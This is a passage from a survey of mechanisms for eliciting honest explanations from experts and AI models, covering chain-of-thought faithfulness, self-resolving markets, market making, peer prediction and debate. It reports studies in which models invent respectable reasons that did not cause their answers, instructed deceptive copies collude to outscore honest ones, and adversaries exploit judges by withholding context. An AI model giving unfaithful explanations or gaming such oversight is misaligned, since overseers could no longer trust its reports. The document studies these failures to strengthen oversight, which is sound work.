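Suppose an expert has read an unpublished trial that justifies raising the judge's probability from 60% to 80%. The expert could describe the trial or credit the whole change to an animal study that would carry the same weight. The judge goes to 80% in both cases. The judge then consults a second expert, who has read only the same trial. If the first expert described it, the second has nothing to add and the judge correctly stays at 80%. If the first expert cited the animal study, the second treats the trial as new evidence and moves the judge to 91%. This overconfidence lowers the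 judge's expected score by 0.06, but the first expert's payment doesn't change.

The theorem also assumes that a false explanation takes as much effort as a true one. If the false one is even slightly easier to write, the expert has a reason to prefer it.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest giving each expert a share in the judge's later scores, arguing that only the true explanation lets later experts combine the evidence efficiently. They give the proposal one sentence and no formal proof. With a 10% share, the first expert in the example would lose about 0.006 by citing the wrong source, and the principal could raise the share to strengthen the incentive to be honest. The scheme works only if a later expert has evidence that overlaps with the current expert's. It gives the last expert no incentive to explain their answer honestly, and it doesn't help if the later experts know nothing about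 the trial.

The share also rewards explanations for being useful to others, which is slightly different from accurately describing how the expert reached the answer. A doctor might recognise a disease at a glance and then write a sound textbook argument for the diagnosis. The argument would help the next doctor even though the first didn't use it to reach the diagnosis. AI researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it gives the reasons that produced the answer, and they have found that models often give reasons that support the answer but didn't produce it.

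### How faithful AI models' explanations are

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the question through the written reasoning to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the model goes straight from the question to the answer, and the written reasoning may look plausible even though it did not contribute to the answer.

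The usual test is to plant a hint. *CRoS* (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly, added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and counted how often the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning when it switched to the hinted answer. Results vary widely between studies. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites one study from 2025 in which reasoning models revealed that they had used a hint in only 1 to 20% of cases, and another from 2026 in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. In the second study, a model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did.

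Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted a reason for the answer in the model's chain of thought. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which included Einstein over 99% of the time. At the start of the model's reasoning, they then inserted a sentence telling it to leave Einstein out. One version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and a milder one said that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. With these insertions, the two Qwen models named the expected item in 7 to 14% of their answers, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 26 to 44%.

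Hao and colleagues then asked each model why it had left the item out.

| Model | Admitted the hateful reason | Admitted the milder reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Otherwise the models usually made up a respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. These rates are probably too low, because the criterion for an admission was strict and the researchers asked about all 30,000 altered answers, including those that still contained the item. A planted thought is also an unusual case, since the model didn't produce it. Still, the models gave explanations that fitted the answer but had nothing to do with its cause, which the weak equilibrium permits.

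Models are more open about their reasoning when they need to write it out to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports tests in which eleven models received hints they had to decode, for example by multiplying large numbers or solving a logic puzzle. The models tended to write out the decoding, even when they could have done it silently. But nobody had told them to hide anything, and an expert who gains by hiding a reason may behave differently.

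Rewarding only results could make explanations less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which training on correctness alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without lowering accuracy. A principal also can't rely on the outcome to expose unfaithful explanations. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds no consistent link across models and datasets between how faithful the reasoning is and whether the answer is correct.

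With a model, unlike a person, the principal can rerun the question. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the factor the model called decisive. If a model gives the drug 80% because the trial was randomised, the principal can ask again about a trial that wasn't randomised. If the answer is still 80%, the stated reason wasn't the real one. The principal can also use this test in training, which would reward faithfulness directly rather than through the outcome.

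The test works best on explanations that make specific claims. In an experiment reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people tried to predict a model's answer to a follow-up question. The model's explanation of its first answer helped them most when it stated an explicit criterion that they could apply to the new case. If the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered, they had to guess.

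### Many experts and an AI judge

When a group is too large for one judge to read every explanation, Srinivasan and colleagues propose a *deliberation tree*. A hundred experts might form ten groups of ten, each with a local judge who combines the group's reports into one probability and one explanation and passes them to a top judge. No judge then hears more than ten reports. Judges at both levels ignore anyone who doesn't explain. A proper scoring rule applies at every level, so everyone still has a strict incentive to state their true belief.

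The difficulty is in the summaries. If all ten groups relied on the same trial, each summary must identify it, or the top judge will count it ten times. In the experiments described earlier, Graeber, Noy and Roth found that people who retell information tend to leave out how reliable it is, and each level of the tree adds another retelling. Local judges also have only a weak incentive to give true explanations, because they can pass on any summary that supports their number.

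A language model could do much of this reading. Srinivasan and colleagues think the judge's role suits a model best, because the judge reads and summarises text, and they note that a model would not need payment. The model could also keep a running summary of the evidence for new experts to consult. *AIA Forecaster* describes a system that already uses a model in a related role, to reconcile differing forecasts of the same event. A model can also be easier to bind than a person, because the principal controls what it reads.

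An honest report is the expert's best policy only if the judge responds to it correctly. Suppose an AI judge starts at 60% and is too cautious, moving only halfway, in log odds, towards whatever probability an expert reports. An expert who believes 80% and reports it will leave the judge at 71%. To move the judge to 80%, where the expected payment is highest, the expert has to claim 91%. A judge that overreacts would lead experts to understate their beliefs. The principal should therefore test the judge on questions with known answers before letting experts' earnings depend on it.

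*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* used language models to rate the reasons that people gave for their forecasts. The ratings were better at identifying likely underperformers than at finding the best forecasters. It may therefore be safer for a judge to discount a badly argued report than to give extra weight to a well-argued one.

### What experiments have tested

Srinivasan and colleagues' paper is entirely theoretical, and they name experiments as a natural next step. *Evidence Markets*, which builds on it, is also theoretical. Experimenters could run a direct test by paying some experts for improving the judge's score whether or not they explain, and paying others only if they explain. They would then compare the judge's accuracy and the truth of the explanations between the two groups.

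The closest experiment is in *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025). One copy of a model stated a probability with its reasons, and a second copy argued to change that probability as much as possible. The first copy then stated a new probability, and the exchange continued until its answers settled or it had given ten. Gho and colleagues compared its last answer with its first on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on average for Qwen models. The average change ranged from −1.0 to +2.7 points for GPT models and from −0.9 to +5.0 for Llama models. OpenAI's two open-weight models each got worse on four of the five sets.

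This is weak evidence for the deliberation mechanism. The arguing model had instructions to move the judge as far as it could, regardless of the truth, and nobody rewarded it once the right answer was known. Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies acted in good faith. The judge also had up to nine more chances to think than in the baseline, and it might have improved just by reconsidering its answer that many times.

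*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes another experiment, in which ten AI agents traded under a logarithmic market scoring rule on 50 questions whose outcomes the researchers knew. Each agent began with $100 and kept its winnings from one question to the next, so accurate agents gained more influence over the price. The agents saw the price but not one another's reasons. They were all right or all wrong on the same question far more often than independent forecasters would have been, and trading can't correct an error that every trader shares.

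## Rewarding explanations when the outcome will never be known

A scoring rule needs a known outcome, which many important questions lack. Nobody will observe how many people would have died without a particular health policy, and a forecast about the distant future can't be scored in time to pay anyone. Many of the questions people would like to ask advanced AI systems have the same problem. A principal can still score experts against a substitute for the truth, such as a later and better-informed opinion, the judge's own final belief, or the answers of other experts. But an expert may then earn more by influencing the substitute than by being right.

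### A later, better-informed opinion

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last expert's opinion. Experts arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and state a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the last report is *r*, an expert who moved the market from *p* to *q* earns

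$$r \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

This is the payment from the previous section, averaged as if *r* were the true probability. An expert who raises the chance that a drug works from 60% to 80% earns 0.19 if the last report, *r*, is 90% and loses 0.20 if it is 50%.

An expert who honestly reports 80% should expect the last report to be 80% on average. Later evidence may move it up or down, but an expert who could predict the direction would already believe a different number. The honest expert therefore expects to earn 0.09, the same as if the outcome were going to be known.

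The last expert reads the earlier reports and can be misled by them. If the last expert knows nothing else and copies the reported number, an earlier expert who believes 80% does better by claiming 95%. Later evidence weakens the effect of the false claim. The table assumes that each later piece of evidence is independent and points the right way 70% of the time.

| Later pieces of evidence | Average last report after a false 95% | Expected payment for claiming 95% | Expected payment for an honest 80% |
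|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 91% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 87% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 83% | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The market therefore scores only the experts who have at least *k* others after them, and pays the last *k* a flat fee. Because the market closes at random, experts can't know which group they will be in when they report. Srinivasan and colleagues derive how large *k* must be. If every expert's evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, their bound guarantees that a lie followed by 45 more reports shifts the expected last report by at most one percentage point. If the evidence is right only 55% of the time, the same guarantee requires 461 later reports. With *k* = 45 and a 1% chance of closing after each report, the market would run for 100 reports on average, and each expert would have a 64% chance of being scored.

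Even then, a very slight exaggeration, such as 81% for 80%, would pay a little. The proof of strict honesty rules this out by assuming that each expert's evidence takes one of a limited number of forms, so nobody can credibly claim a number right next to the true one. If the principal doesn't know how far apart the credible numbers are, they can make the gain from lying small but can't eliminate it. The proof also assumes that the experts share a prior, reason correctly, care only about their average payment and hold evidence that is independent once the truth is given. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, but not the only one. The experts could all repeat the current number, though they would then earn nothing, which is less than honesty would earn them. They could also all swap yes and no, in which case the incentives work just as well but the market gives the wrong answer.

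Hiding the report from the person whose forecast sets the payment doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an expert believes 80%, the shared prior is 50%, and that person will see only one piece of evidence, which is right 70% of the time. The expert expects that person to say 55% on average, and so does best to report 55% rather than 80%. A principal who has *k* trusted experts could instead have them report last in the market, which would remove the doubt about whether the last reports are honest.

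Nobody seems to have run such a market as a proper test. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes a close case in which researchers ran an ordinary prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate, then settled it at the final prices when the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected payment on the real results. The review warns that if traders know an ordinary market will settle at its own final price, the market is a bubble, because nothing ties the price to the truth.

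In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan and colleagues adapt the idea to explanations. The principal also acts as the judge and again ignores any report without an explanation. The process stops at random, and the principal pays each expert for moving the principal's stated belief towards its final value. The paper argues informally that this encourages honesty, since an expert has little hope of misleading the principal for long and later experts can correct a misleading explanation.

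The 2023 proof doesn't carry over directly, because it requires every later expert to have independent evidence, whereas explanations are useful in the overlap model because evidence is not independent. In that model, when any two experts share half their evidence and α = 1, all the later experts together add only as much new evidence as the first expert had, however many there are. That may be too little to dilute a false report. But later experts have some of the same evidence as the first expert and can say so if the first expert misdescribes it. The safest lie is therefore about evidence nobody else can see, such as an unpublished trial.

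### The judge's own final belief

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed scoring against what the judge will eventually think. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, describes a way to train two models together:

1. The predictor states the probability that a human judge will end up answering yes.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to change this prediction as much as possible.
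3. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives an answer. Training rewards the predictor for having predicted it.

Developers then discard the adversary and use the predictor to answer questions. The predictor is like a dealer who quotes a price, and the adversary is like a trader who profits by moving it.

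Suppose the predictor starts at 60% for the drug. The adversary cites a successful trial, and the prediction rises to 80%. The adversary can then get more reward by pointing out that the trial had only 20 patients, which lowers the prediction to 65%. After enough training, the predictor should account for both arguments in advance and start at 65%. A lie may move the prediction for a round, but the adversary then gets the most reward by exposing it. Hubinger would also let the adversary question a stored copy of its earlier self to find contradictions. The hope is that only the truth will have no good argument left against it, so the prediction will settle there.

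The proposal resembles an older one by Katja Grace for buying the truth from a liar, in which the buyer pays whenever the liar changes the buyer's mind. A liar who plans ahead can exploit this by releasing information one piece at a time. If one fact raises a belief by 30 points and another lowers it by 30, the liar earns nothing for revealing both at once but earns money for two changes by revealing them separately. Hubinger therefore requires the adversary to be *myopic*, meaning it optimizes only for the reward for its current argument, and suggests using the predictor to help check that it is.

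A drawback of myopia is that it can reward leaving out context. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which the prediction for an event starts at 10%. A striking claim raises it to 40%, but the claim together with its proper context raises it only to 20%, so anyone paid for the immediate change will leave out the context. In market making, the adversary could supply the context in the next round and earn a second reward for bringing the prediction back down. The damage is therefore temporary if the process runs long enough, but a principal who pays once and stops is left with a prediction of 40%.

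Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting buyers of information buy further information about an offer before they decide, and repeating this to a fixed depth. The buyer must also remember what the deeper levels revealed. For example, someone who learns that raw legumes are toxic, but forgets that boiling removes the toxins, will needlessly choose rice instead. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also extend market making beyond yes-or-no questions, though they call their scoring scheme imperfect.

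A more basic objection is that the judge's settled belief may be false. Hubinger concedes that a judge might find false arguments more convincing than true ones even after hearing both. The listeners in the earlier experiment who believed that active fund managers beat the market are a small example, because listeners have to grasp the importance of the argument about fees before it can correct them. An adversary might find a text that persuades the judge to stop reading. Some questions would take people decades to think through. If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns what the judge thinks at that point, when the judge's belief may be far from settled.

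Training also may not reach the stable point. Suppose there are 100 coins on a table, and the judge sees only the coins that the adversary reveals. The judge estimates the number of heads as the heads it has seen plus half of the hidden coins. If the adversary always reveals every coin, a good predictor gives the true number immediately and the adversary earns nothing. If the adversary reveals coins unpredictably, the predictor can't tell which coins the judge will see, and each newly revealed coin shifts its prediction a little. So training may favour an unpredictable adversary over an informative one. One reply is that a properly myopic adversary would ignore how its habits affect the predictor, but ordinary trial-and-error training doesn't guarantee that the adversary will be myopic.

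The judge must also be able to reach the right answer from the arguments. A judge who can add only two numbers at a time needs 999 additions to check the sum of 1,000 numbers. The adversary could shorten the check by citing the predictor's answers to smaller sums, if the judge trusts them. But then the predictor's errors can support each other. For example, the wrong answer 8 − 5 = 2 can be used to justify the wrong answer 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa.

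The earlier experiment by Gho and colleagues tested a simplified version of market making and leaves most of these doubts open, because it involved no training and no separate judge whose belief the first copy had to predict. It also used a loose test for whether an answer had settled, allowing three successive predictions to differ by up to 20 percentage points. The benefit depended heavily on the model. Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model gained 11 to 18 percentage points on every set of questions, while the smallest Qwen model hardly changed. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can follow the arguments and still have room to improve.

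### Other experts' answers

In the third substitute, the principal asks several experts separately and compares their answers. This method, called *peer prediction*, needs neither a last expert nor a judge who understands the question. It comes from work on tasks such as labelling data and grading coursework, where checking every answer is impractical.

Paying experts simply for agreeing works badly. Suppose a drug is as likely to work as not, and two experts examine separate evidence, each reaching the right answer 80% of the time. The middle column of the table gives each expert's average earnings if the principal pays 1 for matching answers.

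| What the two experts do | Payment for matching | Payment for helping to predict the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both report what they found | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| One reports honestly, the other always says yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always say yes | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of what they found | 0.68 | 0.07 |

Honesty is an equilibrium, because an expert who expects the other to be honest earns 0.68 by being honest too and 0.50 by always saying yes. But always saying yes is also an equilibrium, and it earns both experts more for no work. If the drug had only a 10% chance of working, honesty would not be an equilibrium, because an expert whose evidence favoured the drug would expect the other to say yes only 38% of the time and would do better to say no.

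The usual fix is to reward the first expert for information instead of agreement. A third party predicts the second expert's answer twice, before and after reading the first expert's answer, and the first expert's reward is the improvement in the prediction's logarithmic score. An expert who always gives the same answer earns nothing, because that answer doesn't improve the prediction. In the case with the 10% chance, the expert whose evidence favours the drug now expects to earn 0.04 for saying so and to lose 0.04 for denying it.

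This works only if the third party notices how the experts behave. If both experts always say yes and the third party still assumes they are honest, each earns 0.31 instead of nothing. The behavior in the last row of the table is harder to rule out, because an answer and its exact opposite carry the same information.

The same limit appears in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), which rewards language models in a related way. For two experts answering many yes-or-no questions, the method tabulates how often each pair of answers occurs and takes the determinant of that table. In the example above, honest experts both say yes 34% of the time, both say no 34% of the time and disagree in each direction 16% of the time, so the determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If either expert always says yes, the determinant is zero. The reward uses the square of the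 determinant, so an expert who swaps yes and no earns as much as an honest one. The paper therefore proves that honesty is best only up to a relabelling of the answers. A principal would need a few questions with known answers to tell which labelling the models are using.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model scores each answer by how much it helps to predict the others. The score covers the whole written answer, typically 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning, so it rewards the explanation as well as the conclusion. However, it rewards the explanation only as far as it helps to predict what the other models wrote, so a true reason with no bearing on their answers adds nothing to the score.

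The researchers collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields and hid the correct answers. To test peer prediction scores as a training signal, they first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less truthful. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on ratings from an AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

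In a second set of tests, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, and checked whether they could use the scores to tell the copies apart. Ratings from AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap grew, and worked well when it was more than 100 times. The proposed reason is that a weak scoring model can't work out the answer alone and relies on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one hurts it more. The pattern also held for a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human ratings.

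On a single question, however, the scores are unreliable. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on which models did the scoring and answering. With a scoring model of 7 billion parameters, higher scores went with slightly less accurate answers, while an AI judge of that size did better than any peer prediction setup in the comparison. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. So peer prediction looks most useful for reasoning tasks where the principal has no judge anywhere near as strong as the experts.

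The honesty proof covers an expert who lies alone but not a group that lies together. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of one model. With a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, one deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better. With a much smaller scoring model, the honest copies still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

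### When experts make the same mistakes

Experts can agree on something false without conspiring. Suppose the two experts in the table are copies of one model that is right 80% of the time, and they always give the same answer. Each answer predicts the other perfectly, so each copy earns 0.69 under peer prediction. That is about ten times what an independent expert of the same accuracy earns, even though the principal learns no more from both copies' answers than from one.

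In a self-resolving market, an expert who is right can lose if all the others share a mistake. Suppose a market stands at 60%, and an expert who knows of a fatal flaw in the drug trial lowers it to 20%. If the experts who follow are copies of a model that can't see the flaw, and the market finishes at 90%, the first expert loses 0.92. The later experts, who were supposed to correct errors, have instead undone a correction. In market making the failure is harder to notice, because an adversary with the same blind spot as the predictor never finds the argument that would change the prediction. Gho and colleagues used the same model as both adversary and predictor, so their experiment couldn't detect this.

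Qiu and colleagues found that peer prediction still exposes deceptive models when the participants come from different model families. But only some of the models in those tests were misleading, either because they were instructed to deceive or because ordinary training on human ratings had made them misleading. A mistake that every honest model makes is harder to detect, because no answer contradicts it. Using different developers' models helps only if their errors differ, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* found that the strongest general-purpose models make closely correlated forecasts. A principal can measure how often models give the same wrong answer to questions with known answers, though the rate may be higher on questions that nobody can check.

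## Choosing between one speaker and two opposed speakers

Peer prediction rewards experts without anyone having to judge their arguments. A principal who has a judge can instead base the reward on the judge's verdict. The simplest way to do this is *consultancy*, in which one speaker argues for an answer, the judge may ask questions, and the speaker's reward rises with the judge's confidence in that answer. A consultant therefore gains by moving the judge towards that answer whether or not it is true, while an expert in the deliberation mechanism gains by moving the judge towards the truth.

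A consultant who argues for a drug will describe the trials in which it worked and keep quiet about the others. Bowman points out that consultants have some reason to cooperate, because a judge who notices an evasion can rule against them. But to notice it, the judge has to think of every question a well-informed critic would ask.

### When one speaker is enough

A suspicious judge can sometimes learn the whole truth from a single biased speaker. Suppose a company tested a drug on ten patients, and its expert can show the judge the result or say nothing, but can't fake it. An expert with ten recoveries will show them. A judge who hears nothing can then rule out ten, so an expert with nine recoveries is better off showing them than letting the judge assume something worse. The same reasoning applies to eight recoveries, then seven, until silence can only mean that nobody recovered.

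Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when this works. The evidence must be verifiable, and the judge must know which facts matter, know what the speaker wants, and be shrewd enough to draw the right conclusion from silence. A judge who isn't sure that the trial ever took place can't draw that conclusion, because the expert may have nothing to show. The judge of an AI system usually has the same problem, since nobody has a list of the information the system has.

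A second speaker doesn't always help such a judge. Two companies whose drugs share a side effect will both keep quiet about it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition makes up for a judge's ignorance if the speakers' interests are opposed enough. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, full disclosure requires at least one speaker to want the truth known, whatever it is. The prosecutor who mixed 29 innocent defendants in with 30 guilty ones succeeded because nobody in court wanted the judge to know which were which. A defence lawyer who could prove the innocence of those 29 would have done so, and the judge would have decided all 100 cases correctly.

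### The rules of debate

Irving and colleagues built this opposition into a game for two AI models:

1. Both models see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most useful true information.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the third statement would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason, so the exchange should continue until neither model expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The exchange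 leaves out most of what one could say about either place. But if both models argue as well as possible, the single line of argument they choose is evidence about all the lines they left out, because either model would have switched to a better line if there were one.

Debate assumes that sustaining a lie is harder than refuting one. If that is right, a model that lies can expect to lose, so each model does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. After training, developers could then skip the debate and just ask a model for its answer. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test separately for each kind of question and judge, though for some questions one can prove that the liar loses.

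### Finding the disputed entry

Suppose two speakers have read all 1,024 of a company's invoices and disagree about the total. The first says £50,000 and the second says £49,900. The judge doesn't have time to add up the invoices.

The judge asks the first speaker for the totals of the two halves. The first speaker says that invoices 1 to 512 come to £26,000 and the rest to £24,000, and the judge checks that these add up to £50,000. The second speaker says that the first half is wrong. The first speaker must now split the £26,000 between two groups of 256, and the second speaker again names the group that is wrong. Each step halves the disputed group, so after ten steps only invoice 337 is left, which the first speaker claims is for £150. The judge takes out the invoice, sees that it is for £50, and rules against the first speaker.

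If the first speaker's total is wrong and its two parts add up to it, at least one of the parts is wrong too, so the opponent can keep picking a wrong part until a single invoice exposes the error. An honest first speaker can't lose this way, because the true figures add up whichever half the opponent picks, and the last invoice matches. The judge has done ten additions and read one invoice, instead of doing the 1,023 additions needed to total the whole pile. A million invoices would take only 20 steps. However, the judge has learned only that £50,000 is wrong. To find out whether £49,900 is right, the judge has to make the second speaker defend it in the same way.

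The method works only if the judge can look at the last invoice. Irving and colleagues note that two speakers can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge will never see the coin. The method also requires an opponent who can tell which half is wrong, and in some long arguments nobody can find the flaw.

### How hard a question a debate can settle

Computer scientists classify problems by the work needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues used this classification to compare what the same judge can settle with different numbers of speakers. They assumed that the judge can do only a moderate amount of work, which grows as a fixed power of the question's length, while the speakers have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

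| Speakers | What the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions the judge can answer alone | P |
| One, with one turn | Whether a puzzle has a solution, if the judge can check a solution once someone shows it | NP |
| Two, with one turn each | Whether some design survives every possible attack | Σ₂P |
| Two, with as many turns as the judge has time for | Who wins a long board game if both sides play perfectly | PSPACE |

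PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is counting the prime numbers with up to 1,000 digits. There are far too many numbers to check, but two opposed speakers can keep halving the range, each time choosing a half where their counts differ, until they disagree about a single number. The judge can then test whether that number is prime. A lone speaker with one turn could state the count, but nobody knows how to write a proof short enough for the judge to check.

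The result assumes ideal speakers, but the honest one may need an impossible amount of computing to play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) designs debates in which the honest speaker needs only a moderate number of steps, even against a liar who can take exponentially many. It also covers computations that involve chance. In the original game, a liar could choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. In the new one, each speaker contributes a random number at every step and the rules combine the two, so neither speaker controls the randomness.

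The judge may also need to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of the question and the transcript a judge must look at. Suppose the speakers disagree about the result of a computation with a million simple operations, each of which combines two bits into one. The first speaker writes down the result of every operation, and the second points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the 20 bits that give its location, the disputed result and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. The paper proves that for any question a debate can settle for a judge with limited time, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. For a question of a million bits, it puts the figure at about 20. If the answer depends on every bit of the question,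 no debate can do much better, even if the judge picks places to check at random.

This reduces the judge's work but adds to the speakers', because the transcript is as long as the computation. It also gives the judge very little explanation. A judge who has read one invoice out of 1,024 knows that the first speaker's total was wrong, but knows almost nothing else about the company's spending. If the first speaker is honest, the judge accepts the total because an opponent with an incentive to find an error couldn't.

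### Rival advisers in economics

Economists have other reasons for preferring two partisans to one neutral expert. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) starts from the effort needed to find evidence. Suppose a regulator extends a drug's use if only evidence of benefit turns up, withdraws the drug if only evidence of harm turns up, and otherwise changes nothing. Searching for each kind of evidence takes effort worth 1 and succeeds half the time.

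If pay depends only on the decision, a single investigator has no reason to search on both sides. Two searches change the decision half the time, the same as one search, because the second is as likely to cancel a finding as to supply one. This is true whatever the regulator pays for each of the three decisions. But the regulator can pay one investigator slightly more than 4 if the drug's use is extended, and pay another the same if the drug is withdrawn. Each will then search, because searching wins the payment one time in four. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to payments that also depend on the information provided, and again finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial experts.

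Glazer and Rubinstein's *Debates and Decisions* (2000) starts instead from the listener's limited time. In a drug-trial version of their model, the speakers know the results of five trials, each equally likely to favour the drug or not. The listener wants to approve the drug if at least three trials favour it, but has time to hear about only two.

With one speaker, who wants approval, the listener can divide the trials into two groups, 1 and 2 in one and 3, 4 and 5 in the other, and approve the drug only if the speaker shows two favourable trials from the same group. Any three trials include two from the same group, so the speaker can always win approval for a drug that deserves it. The listener makes a mistake in only four of the 32 possible cases. Accepting any two favourable trials would be worse, because the listener would make a mistake in all ten cases where exactly two are favourable.

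With two speakers, the first shows a favourable trial and the second tries to rebut it with an unfavourable one. The following rules reduce the mistakes to three cases.

| Favourable trial shown first | Unfavourable trials that count as a rebuttal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 or 5 |
| 5 | 3 |

An unfavourable trial 5 rebuts trial 2 but not trial 1, although all five trials are equally informative. Glazer and Rubinstein conclude that under the best rules, the weight of a counter-argument depends on the argument it answers. A listener who simply compared the evidence on each side would do worse. Adding an opponent brings only a small gain in this example, one case in 32, because well-designed rules for a single speaker already get most cases right.

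All these economists assume that speakers can hide evidence but can't forge it. But Irving and colleagues let debaters claim anything, and the judge only has to be able to check the claim that finally decides the dispute. Bowman's version of debate is closer to the economists' assumption. He wants debaters to back every factual claim with something the judge can check, such as a link to a scientific paper or code to run.

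### How the truth can lose

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) used a simple mathematical model to test whether debate favors honesty. The model's world consists of separate facts, and each statement reveals one. The speakers don't lie, because the judge could check any fact that an opponent challenged. The judge updates correctly on each fact, but ignores why the speaker chose it and stops listening after a fixed number of statements. Each speaker wants the judge's final belief to be closer to their own answer than to their opponent's.

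The honest speaker wins if each speaker has time to reveal every relevant fact, but can lose completely if they are even one fact short. Suppose a machine works only if all 20 of its parts are sound, and all of them are. The judge thinks each part is as likely to be broken as sound, and each speaker may make ten statements. The honest speaker shows that ten parts are sound, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge then thinks the machine has a 1 in 1,024 chance of working.

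In the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, the honest speaker would win this dispute easily by saying that all 20 parts are sound and challenging the opponent to name a broken one. The simple model doesn't allow such general claims, which Kovařík and Carey consider critical to whether debate works. The invoice method also depends on them, because the first speaker commits to a total before showing any invoices.

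Two other failures are harder to fix. On some questions, the judge's belief never settles. If the question is whether the number of broken parts is odd, each newly revealed broken part reverses the answer. A judge who expects no more of them will swing between being nearly certain the number is odd and nearly certain it is even. A losing speaker can also stall by raising an objection that sounds serious and takes time to answer. The speaker who raised the passport objection in the holiday debate would have won if the judge had stopped listening right after it.

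Debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, such as separate trials of a drug. Each speaker's best strategy is then to present their strongest evidence first, and the order of speaking makes no difference. But a short debate can still mislead the judge. Suppose two large trials each multiply the odds that the drug works by 4, ten small ones each multiply them by 1.2, and three large ones each divide them by 4. Starting from even odds, all the evidence together makes it 61% likely that the drug works.

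| Trials each side may present | Judge's final belief that the drug works |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 12 | 61% |

The third round moves the judge away from the truth, because one side still has a strong trial left and the other has only weak ones. Irving and colleagues suggest having one speaker summarise all the evidence and letting the other challenge any part of the summary. That would work well here, because the log odds of independent trials add up just as the invoices do. Irving and colleagues are less sure it works when considerations combine in more complicated ways.

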